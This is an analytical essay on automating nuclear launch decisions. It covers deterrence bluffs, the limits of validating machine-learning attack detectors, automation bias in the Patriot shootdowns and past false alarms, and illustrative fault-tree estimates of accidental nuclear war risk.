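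Schelling observed that talk can involve little risk or sacrifice when actions involve more, so actions are better evidence of what a government intends. He also noted that some truths are hard to prove even for people who badly want to be believed, such as a prisoner under torture who really does not know the secret. A state without an automatic launch system has the same difficulty proving that it has none if its enemies suspect otherwise.

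An enemy would have to judge the claim by indirect evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz think it would be more believable if the state were losing a war, if its ruler were known to distrust his army, or if he had publicly staked his reputation on it. Spies and intercepted messages might confirm or contradict the claim. They add that progress in frontier AI makes it technically plausible, though judging by Perimeter, it was plausible long before.

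Reputation is probably the weakest of these signals. A leader caught lying may not be believed the next time he announces something. But an enemy may have no way to expose a false claim of automatic launch except by launching a nuclear attack, which would matter more to the leader than his reputation.

### How much belief is enough?

A state can deter an attacker without convincing it that an automatic launch system exists. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, describes a game in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish or accept. Punishing also harms the threatener, so every threat is somewhat implausible, but the threatener only has to make it plausible enough for the victim to comply.

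Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from a first strike and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,000). Suppose also that retaliation is 0.5 per cent likely without a launch machine, because the strike would kill the leaders and cut their communications, and 90 per cent likely with one. If *b* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the machine exists, the threat deters when

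0.005 × (1 − *b*) + 0.9 × *b* > 0.01

This is true when *b* is above about 0.6 per cent.

| Belief that the machine exists | Chance of retaliation | Attacker's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | +5 |
| 0.6% | 1.04% | −0.4 |
| 5% | 5% | −40 |
| 100% | 90% | −890 |

In this example, a bluff that the attacker thinks is 95 per cent likely to be false still deters the strike. A proven machine would make the strike look far worse, but the attacker is deterred either way. The bluff also carries no risk that a faulty sensor will launch a missile. If a state can easily create this much belief, building the machine adds accident risk and almost no deterrence.

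The result depends heavily on how much damage retaliation would do. In the earlier example of a ruler with few warheads, retaliation would do only 15 units of damage to the attacker, and was 50 per cent likely from officers and 90 per cent likely from a machine. The attacker would be deterred only if it thought the chance that the machine exists was more than 42 per cent. A bluff is therefore least reliable for a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal, which may have the most reason to bluff.

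A crisis can have a similar effect. If the attacker in the original example came to see war as unavoidable, it might value a first strike at 200 units instead of 10. The belief needed to deter it would then rise from 0.6 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Real people may not follow such calculations. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first study, 56 per cent of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied an explicit threat, but 45 per cent supported defying it. They may have valued the defence of an ally very highly, or doubted their own estimates. A government may therefore be harder to deter than the example suggests, or easier if its leaders refuse to accept any visible chance of losing a city.

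Bluffs also deter less as they become more common. Suppose the attacker starts with a 0.2 per cent suspicion that the machine exists, which is too low to deter it. It thinks every state with a machine would announce it, and one in ten states without one would lie. An announcement then raises its estimate to about 2 per cent, which is enough to deter it. If it thinks every state would announce a machine whether or not it had one, its estimate stays at 0.2 per cent and it attacks.

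### What a bluff can cost

A false announcement can't directly cause an accidental launch, but rivals who believe it may respond as they would to a real system, including by attacking sooner. Suppose the state in the original example announces that its system will go on duty next month. A strike now has an expected value of +5 for the attacker, but a strike next month would have an expected value of −40 if the attacker gives the announcement even a 5 per cent chance of being true. An attacker that might have waited in the hope of a settlement now has a reason to strike before the system goes on duty. A system that its owner switches on only in a crisis creates the same incentive early in every crisis.

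Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small chance of attack might multiply as each side worries about what the other fears. If a state falsely claims to have an automatic launch system, its rival may put forces on alert in case the system malfunctions. The bluffing state may then mistake the alert for preparation to attack, and it lacks the assurance of retaliation that a real system would provide.

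A false announcement may also lead the rival to build a real system. The rival cannot tell that the announcement is false, and its generals may argue that they should be at least as prepared as the enemy. The bluffing state would then face the risk of an accident with its rival's system, despite having avoided that risk with its own. The British experiments provide no direct evidence on this, because their questions covered military spending and disarmament, not automating Britain's own weapons.

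A bluff also leaves the state unprotected if attackers don't believe it. In the example, the state would then have only a 0.5 per cent chance of retaliating. A government that had relied on its bluff might have put off buying mobile missiles or better communications that would have raised that chance.

### Declared and actual automation

What a state declares and what it has built can differ in either direction.

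| | The state has automated | The state has not automated |
|---|---|---|
| **It declares automation** | Russia in the Estonia experiments | North Korea, probably |
| **It does not declare automation** | The Soviet Union with Perimeter, in part | Britain |

No state is known to have both declared and built a machine that launches without a further human decision. Russia comes closest with Perimeter, which it has publicly acknowledged, although officers probably still make the final decision. A state that did both would get the full deterrent effect if others believed it, but it would run the full risk of an accident either way. It would also have to decide how much to reveal about the trigger. A vague description might leave an enemy unsure which actions would trigger a launch, whereas a precise one could help the enemy attack in a way the sensors would miss.

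North Korea has promised to strike "automatically", but it probably has no machine that would do so. The promise could still deter an attacker, who cares whether retaliation will follow, regardless of whether a computer or an officer orders it. If North Korean officers have standing orders to fire, the word "automatically" overstates North Korea's technology more than it overstates the danger. Kim Jong Un also benefits because South Korea cannot disprove the threat by failing to find a machine.

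The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, reportedly because its main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders. An enemy who does not know that such a system exists may do something that sets it off.

A state that does not claim to have a launch machine, such as Britain with its letters of last resort, may still benefit if rivals suspect it has one. In the worked example, an attacker that privately put the chance of a hidden machine at 1 per cent would be deterred without any announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could deliberately encourage this suspicion by neither confirming nor denying that it has a system, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. The state would avoid the embarrassment of being caught in a lie, but a rival that feared a hidden machine might still build its own in response.

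## Can machine learning be validated to detect a real nuclear attack?

Engineers can test whether a machine-learning program detects missile launches, but not whether it would recognise a nuclear attack. A rocket gives off a hot plume whether it carries a warhead or a satellite, so engineers can test a detector on the hundreds of rockets launched around the world each year. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of launches, they need it to catch about 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and ordinary launches supply that many within a few years. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers have no real attacks to test it on.

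A warning system has to distinguish an attack from a test or a sensor fault. A government that fears attack might also want it to predict one from the enemy's preparations. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of an imminent pre-emptive strike. A country preparing to strike first can look much like one readying its missiles because it fears being struck. They conclude that machine learning could at best detect that something unusual was happening.

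An untested detector might still work well in a real attack, but nobody could know beforehand how well.

### Learning from simulated attacks

Without real attacks to learn from, a program has to learn from simulated ones. Research on similar problems suggests that this is a poor substitute. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that detectors trained only on artificial images often do worse on real infrared ones. As a remedy, it studies training a detector mainly on artificial scenes and then adjusting it with a few real images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that artificial images help when they supplement real ones. Both approaches need at least some real examples.

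More simulations may not help much. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a review of software that finds small, distant objects, compares results on a large artificial dataset and a smaller real one. The software typically performs much worse on the artificial set, even though that set has far more training images. This is only weak evidence, because the artificial images may be harder.

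A simulation also contains only what its designers thought of. If they assume that an enemy would begin with a large salvo from known silos, the program learns to recognise large salvos. It will then do well on other simulations built on the same assumption, so it will seem to work. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer of the think tank Chatham House points out that crisis data differ from peacetime data, so a program trained on peacetime data could misread signals just when they matter most.

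### Unfamiliar conditions and confident mistakes

War changes what sensors record, because fires and explosions add heat, jamming adds noise, and some sensors stop working. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) measured how changes in input affected a program that predicts danger from camera images. Under familiar conditions, the program ranked a dangerous case above a safe one about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure fell to between 68 and 77 per cent when the researchers darkened or blurred the images, or introduced a bias or a delay.

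Three measures of the program's confidence, based on its own predictions, were barely better than chance at telling familiar inputs from altered ones. An officer who relied on such a score would get little warning that the program was processing unfamiliar inputs.

A confidence score is *well calibrated* if events that a program rates as 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration errors were much larger on two unfamiliar sets of images. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration worsened under new conditions even though accuracy partly held up, and evidence that larger models with more training data tend to do better on both measures. *CALIBER* (2026) improved language models' estimates of their own confidence on unfamiliar questions, but still found the task challenging.

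None of these studies tested missile-warning software, so their figures do not apply to it. The studies do show that the problem is common and that better AI can reduce it. But even with a more capable model, engineers would have no real attacks on which to measure the improvement.

One partial remedy is a separate program that flags unfamiliar inputs. In the camera study, this kind of program detected altered conditions far better than the predictor's own confidence did. A warning centre could use one to tell officers when to distrust the detector. But a real nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar, so the program could flag an attack as well as a strange fault.

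### Deception and shared errors

An enemy can choose what the sensors see, which makes ordinary test results less useful. A detector that has rejected a thousand known decoys may still fail against the next one, because the enemy will design it to exploit the detector's remaining weaknesses. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues described how an enemy could alter a signal so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns to make errors. Training on altered signals helped somewhat, but the researchers knew of no full solution at the time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists vulnerability to such attacks among the risks of poorly validated military AI.

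A country planning a first strike would want the detector to miss its missiles, while a third party hoping to start a war between two others would want a false alarm. If designers make the detector more sensitive so that an attacker cannot hide, they also make it easier for a third party to set off a false alarm.

Comparing satellite and radar data protects against false alarms only if the two systems do not fail for the same reason. Machine learning can give them a common cause of failure even when the sensors work on different physical principles. If the satellite and radar programs were trained on the same simulated attacks, they may misclassify the same events.

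Several checks weakened together in a well-documented case from conventional air defence. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft after mistaking it for an Iraqi missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, this deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace. The missing equipment may also have made it harder to obtain one set of the codes that identify friendly aircraft. A second, encrypted identification system failed separately, probably because of a power fault on the Tornado.

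### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Take a detector that checks for an attack every ten minutes and gives one false positive per million checks. It makes 52,560 checks a year, so it gives about 0.053 false alarms a year, or one every 19 years. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years and the detector catches 99 per cent of them, it gives 0.00099 true alarms a year. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

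0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.0526) ≈ 1.8 per cent

An officer who knew only that the detector was "99.9999 per cent accurate" would probably expect a much higher figure.

A second sensor can change the result greatly, but only if it rarely makes the same errors as the first. The table assumes that the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of the real attacks that the first one detects.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
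|---|---|---|
| One detector | One in 19 years | 2% |
| A second sensor repeats one in ten of its false alarms | One in 190 years | 16% |
| A second sensor repeats one in a thousand | One in 19,000 years | 95% |

An alarm is also more credible in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the risk of attack rose to 1 per cent a month, about 69 per cent of alarms from the single detector would be genuine. But a crisis brings missile tests, jamming and unusual troop movements. If these made false alarms ten times as frequent, only about 18 per cent would be genuine.

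Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance in the 2003 Iraq war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board that counted, in the first 30 days, 41,000 aircraft flights and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. A system that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have produced 41 false targets and at most nine real ones.

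### How long would a test take?

A government that ran the detector for years before relying on it still could not establish that false alarms are very rare. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. Twenty years without a false alarm would therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 years, the detector would have to run for about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

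A clean record can be misleading. Only 2 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the last example are genuine, yet it has about a 35 per cent chance of going twenty years without a false alarm.

Running 150 copies of the program for twenty years would not provide 3,000 independent years of operation if all the copies monitored the same sky, because they would record the same sunlight, rocket tests and absence of war. Engineers can simulate any number of years, but the value of those years depends on how realistic the simulation is. Retraining the program also changes it, so its old record no longer fully applies.

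Rule-based warning systems face the same arithmetic, but they depend less on testing because engineers can also check the rules directly.

### Can a human supervisor catch the errors?

The usual remedy for an unreliable detector is to have a person check its output. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show two different ways this can fail.

The Tornado was descending towards its base when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and "trust the Patriot system", but not to spot false alarms. They fired and killed both men on board the Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft,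 because its flight path was changing.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until a person had checked again. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead.

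The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that his order would launch a missile, so keeping a person in the loop gave no protection. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

In *Not by widgets alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley named automation bias as one of the two main causes. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how militaries buy and develop software. The inquiry's findings are consistent with both explanations, since crews trusted the system too much and the designers had given it poor criteria. If a warning centre only retrained its officers, it would address their excessive trust but leave poor criteria in the software uncorrected.

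Experiments give some idea of how often people accept bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some switches may have been correct, because the advice was often right.

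In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and counted only rounds in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
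| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

This is evidence that training helps, although the surveys were three years apart and the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. If officers accepted false nuclear alarms as rarely as the cadets accepted wrong advice, they would accept one from the single detector about once in 230 years instead of once in 19. They would still accept false alarms more than four times as often as real attacks occurred.

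The officers would probably do worse than the cadets, who could check the AI against a picture, because an officer with one sensor may have nothing to check it against. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but nobody can extensively test a nuclear-attack detector on real nuclear attacks.

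The experiment also did not examine missed events, because participants always answered before they received advice. Horowitz cites older research in which people with a good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one, partly because they overlooked events the aid did not flag. A state that fears missing an attack could therefore make a miss more likely by giving its officers a detector they trust.

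### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. In the first, people trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes. In the second, the trust gap, they use it too little even as it improves. His example is the leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. The third stage is calibration, when expectations match performance.

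Patriot's history fits the first two stages well. Hawley writes that the army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with the system, which led to complacency. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule took Patriot out of combat.

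In nuclear warning, officers who trust a program too much could believe a false alarm, while those who trust it too little could ignore it when it has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks slightly too much suspicion might help protect against automation bias.

The third stage is hard to reach in nuclear warning because it depends on experience. Crews can learn how often a detector mistakes sunlight for a missile, but they never find out whether it would detect an attack. Decades without an attack may also lead them to trust it more than the evidence justifies. Exercises can help, but Hawley reports that even Patriot crews, who have had combat experience, kept making similar errors in tests that departed from the script.

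### How AI could still make warning safer

Several researchers think AI could reduce the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) that it might lower the rates of both false positives and false negatives, because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Messmer and Horowitz both add that earlier detection would give leaders more time to think. A machine could provide these benefits without being able to recognise a nuclear attack.

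Machine learning is best used for narrow tasks for which real examples exist. A program that distinguishes rocket plumes from sunlight on clouds can learn from many recordings of both. It could then check alarms from an older system. If it removed nine in ten false alarms and only one in a hundred real ones, an alarm that passed both systems would be genuine about 16 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Engineers could test the false-alarm rate on real data, but would have to take the rate of missed attacks partly on trust. An insecure state may be reluctant to do so, because it fears dismissing a real attack more than anything else.

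Better displays could also help. In 1983, the Soviet system showed the officer on duty the words "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that it should have reported the flash that the satellite had measured. The officer would need more time to interpret the signal, but would be less likely to mistake the system's inference for a fact.

More sensors would help most, so poorer states have the least to gain from AI. The United States can check an infrared track against radar and has decades of recorded launches to train models on. North Korea has weak sensors and probably few recordings of its own. AI can extract more information from a radar signal, but it cannot provide the independent observation that a satellite would. A North Korean officer would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew in Kuwait, with a high-confidence warning from a machine, little time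 and no wider view of the situation.

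## How much would automation raise the chance of accidental nuclear war?

Letting a machine launch on warning could make *inadvertent nuclear war* a hundred times more likely, or only twice as likely, depending on how often people would have launched anyway. Inadvertent nuclear war is war that a state starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack, or that an automated system starts by acting on such an error. A dead-hand system that is on only during a crisis should add much less risk, unless a single event can both set off its sensors and cut its communications. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, so all these estimates involve guesswork.

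### How near past alarms came to a launch

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD reported test data as a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who put a training tape into a live computer, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked system. According to *False Alarm*, a memorandum to the president, the warning went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says staff cancelled the alert because neither radars nor satellites showed any missiles.

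A faulty computer chip caused another alarm on 3 June 1980. Missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, bomber crews manned their aircraft, and officers held a threat assessment conference, one stage below the conference that brings in the president. Almost the same false data appeared three days later. Staff contained that alarm before it led to a conference, though some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

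TIME reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to irretrievable action. Brown was defending his own department's system, but his assurance was plausible because people still had to decide whether to launch. The assurance would not hold for a machine that launched on such information.

The usual account of the Soviet alarm of September 1983 credits Stanislav Petrov with preventing a war. The Arms Control Association repeats his later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that Soviet protocol called for treating such an alarm as a real attack and striking back.

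Podvig (2025) disputes much of this in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The computer had apparently sent the alarm automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it. He reported that he judged it false. His crew had found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch, the system was new, and he doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles. Ryabikhin wrote that designers had eliminated the visual channel, but by Podvig's account Petrov's crew used one that night.

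Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were considering acting on this one. If they had believed it, the leaders could at most have issued a "preliminary command" at that point, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Under normal procedure they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig thinks Petrov's report helped, but that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without it.

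In January 1995, a Russian radar raised an alarm when it detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice. The alarm may not have reached the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. He claimed the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal during the incident, but according to Podvig, no disinterested source has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin saw only a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch.

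Two lesser-known Soviet errors are more informative about automation. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode while showing the site to a party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. Machines built to follow any correctly formatted order would have carried it out at all thirty.

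Podvig's account is more detailed than the usual one, but it relies mostly on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available. It also fits poorly with Korobushin's statement that the Soviet Union spent billions of roubles preparing to launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union was technically able to do this, but not that it was the main plan. Specialists also disagree about close calls in general. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) contrasts a study that found many near misses with another that found none since the Second World War.

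### What the models estimate

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk of such a war between the United States and Russia. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. A false alarm in the model starts at a low level, when one sensor reports a possible attack. It normally reaches the middle level if a second sensor agrees, and the top level if officers are confident enough in it to bring in the president. From 1977 to 1983, the American system produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, and either none or two at the middle level. No American false alarm is known to have reached the top level.

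Low-level alarms can become dangerous if they overlap, because a second alarm that arrives before staff have resolved the first may seem to confirm it. Linn Sennott's 1988 chapter *Overlapping False Alarms* addressed this problem. If there are *n* alarms a year and each takes an average of *y* years to resolve, about *n*²*y* alarms a year will begin while another is still open. At 3.5 minutes per alarm, 43 alarms a year produce an overlap about once in 80 years, while 255 produce one about every two years. Six times as many alarms therefore cause about 35 times as many overlaps.

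Even a single alarm can be dangerous if leaders have to decide before staff have resolved it. In Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Russian leaders in a crisis have about 16 minutes to decide if the alarm indicates land-based missiles, and practically none if it indicates missiles from a nearby submarine. The model treats resolution times as exponentially distributed with a mean of 3.5 minutes, so the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). That chance is about 1 per cent after 16 minutes and 100 per cent at zero.

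Crises also lower the standard of proof. In normal times, NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a warning from one sensor would be enough, and the unexplained loss of a sensor could count as a sign of attack. If similar rules still apply, a false intelligence report written by a chatbot could supply one of the two pieces of evidence needed for high confidence.

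Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

| Yearly risk of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. History does little to narrow them. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above 8 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without such a war would still be about 47 per cent (0.98³⁷).

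The model's weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch once a false alarm reached them. For a crisis, the model treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. For calm periods, it counts the Norwegian rocket as one occasion when leaders considered a launch and decided against it, which lowers the average to a third. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin's terminal was never active, the rocket no longer counts as such a case, and the model's rule for missing data raises the average to 50 per cent, even though his account makes the 1995 incident less alarming.

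Podvig's description of Soviet procedure is a more serious challenge to the model, which assumes that both countries might launch before any warhead lands. If Soviet leaders intended to wait for explosions, a false satellite alarm was much less likely to cause a launch than the model implies. The alarm counts are also American and more than forty years old. However, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026) describes a current doctrine for regional warnings under which the United States still risks false warnings to gain more time to alert forces.

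Baum and colleagues widened the model to 14 routes to nuclear war, including deliberate attacks, accidental explosions and false alarms, and listed 60 historical incidents. They published no probabilities because they thought any estimate would involve too much guesswork and probably be badly wrong. They also pointed out that people can study a history without a major nuclear war only because they live in a world that avoided one, so the record may make the risk look lower than it was.

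Nobody appears to have published a model that estimates how AI would change these figures. SIPRI warns that AI could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation but does not quantify the increase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends that the US government weigh better detection against dangers such as automation bias and invented output. War on the Rocks has proposed a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. According to Podvig, Soviet designers once set a similar target, requiring an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Testing whether a machine meets such a limit is much harder than setting one.

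### Replacing the people who decide

The simplest version of these models is a product of three numbers:

yearly risk = alarms per year × chance that an alarm survives checking × chance of launch

The inputs in this and the following calculations are illustrative. If there is one alarm a year, close to the American rate for middle-level alarms of six in seven years, and checking fails to rule out 5 per cent of them, there are 0.05 serious alarms a year. If people launch in response to 1 per cent of these serious alarms, the yearly risk is 0.0005, or one mistaken launch in 2,000 years. If a machine always launches, the risk is 0.05, or one in 20 years.

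| Arrangement | Alarms that survive checking | Chance of launch | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check and decide | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 |
| AI removes nine in ten of the remaining false alarms, and people decide | 0.5% | 1% | 0.00005 |
| The same, but people trust the remaining alarms more | 0.5% | 10% | 0.0005 |
| People check, and a machine always launches | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| AI removes nine in ten, and a machine always launches | 0.5% | 100% | 0.005 |

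AI that only helps check alarms could make an accident ten times less likely. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that automation bias might cancel the benefit, especially among leaders under stress. If a machine makes the final decision, better checking cannot easily make up for the added risk. To keep the risk the same as with a human deciding, the checks would have to let through only one false alarm in 2,000.

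The hundredfold increase comes entirely from the assumption that people would launch in 1 per cent of serious alarms. If they would launch in half of them, as the 2013 model assumes on average for a crisis, a machine only doubles the risk. If they would launch in one of every 10,000, a machine multiplies the risk by 10,000. Automation therefore adds the most danger where officers and leaders are already good at rejecting false alarms.

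By the same reasoning, replacing Petrov alone with a machine in 1983 might have changed little, because the alarm had already gone up the chain of command and other people could still have rejected it. But a machine that replaced the leaders and launched on a satellite's "missile attack" signal could have started a war.

### When one event causes both failures

A dead-hand system needs a separate calculation because a false missile track alone cannot set it off. In most accounts, Perimeter must be on, detect nuclear explosions and lose contact with the leadership. Suppose such a system is on for 30 days a year, its sensors falsely report nuclear explosions at a rate of 0.01 a year, and its communications are down 2 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. The yearly risk is then

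(30 ÷ 365) × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000016

or about one mistaken launch in 60,000 years.

The low figure holds only if the two failures are independent. A conventional strike on the capital might shake the seismic sensors, raise the air pressure and cut the cables to the command post at once. If communications fail half the time when the sensors give a false signal, the risk rises 25-fold, to about 0.0004 a year, or one launch in 2,400 years.

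Even if false signals and communication failures only occasionally share a cause, the risk rises sharply. If one in ten false signals comes from an event that also cuts communications, the chance of losing contact during a false signal rises from 2 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), making the risk about six times as high. Halving the ordinary failure rate of the cables would then reduce the risk by only about 8 per cent. Putting some links where an attack on the capital could not reach them would help more.

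Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* sets out a fault tree for Perimeter but does not estimate any probabilities. For a mistaken launch, a crisis must lead Russia to switch the system on, something must look like an American nuclear attack, and the operator must let the launch proceed. In one scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Moscow while cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. The sensors correctly detect a nuclear explosion, and the officer in the bunker feels the blast but cannot find out who caused it. An attack by a third country could have the same effect. More accurate sensors would not prevent either mistake, because both are about who attacked.

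Barrett also considers meteoroids. In 1990 American satellites detected a possible nuclear explosion over the Pacific, and the Defense Department took months to establish that it was an asteroid. About eight objects a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one should explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years. This is about one-twentieth of the rate assumed above for false signals, so meteoroids are probably a minor danger compared with war.

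The example may understate the risk in wartime because it spreads false signals evenly over the year. A state would switch the system on when it expected an attack, which is also when bombs are most likely to fall near the sensors. If false signals were ten times as frequent during those 30 days, the estimate that assumes a shared cause would rise to 0.004. Requiring the sensors to detect radioactivity as well as shock and pressure would reduce the danger from conventional bombs. A machine that carried out North Korea's clause would lack this protection because the clause covers conventional attacks.

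The calculation also assumes that whoever receives the authority always launches. If duty officers refused half the time, the risk would halve. Podvig cites Soviet documents on a proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a period of threat and warn the adversary. The leadership gave the idea too little support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated that way.

### Would leaders use the extra time?

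A dead hand might also prevent some accidents by letting leaders wait, as former Soviet officers said of Perimeter. Barrett cites a similar argument by Bruce Blair, but adds that it holds only if Russian leaders are confident that the system works.

Suppose that, during a 30-day crisis, leaders without a dead hand would launch in response to 10 per cent of serious false alarms, and that having one would cut this to 5 per cent. Suppose also that serious false alarms occur at a rate of 0.05 a year.

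| | Risk from launch on warning | Risk from the dead hand | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dead hand | 0.00041 | 0 | 0.00041 |
| Dead hand, independent failures | 0.00021 | 0.00002 | 0.00022 |
| Dead hand, shared cause | 0.00021 | 0.00041 | 0.00062 |

The same dead hand nearly halves the total risk when its failures are independent and raises it by half when they are not. It makes the state safer overall if

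serious alarms per year × fall in the chance of launch > false explosion signals per year × chance that communications are down

The length of the crisis does not affect how much the dead hand must reduce the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm to avoid raising the overall risk. With independent failures, that chance has to fall by only 0.4 percentage points. With a shared cause, it has to fall by 10 points, which in this example means that leaders would never launch on a false alarm. If leaders would launch on only 1 per cent of false alarms without the dead hand, no reduction could be large enough in the shared-cause case.

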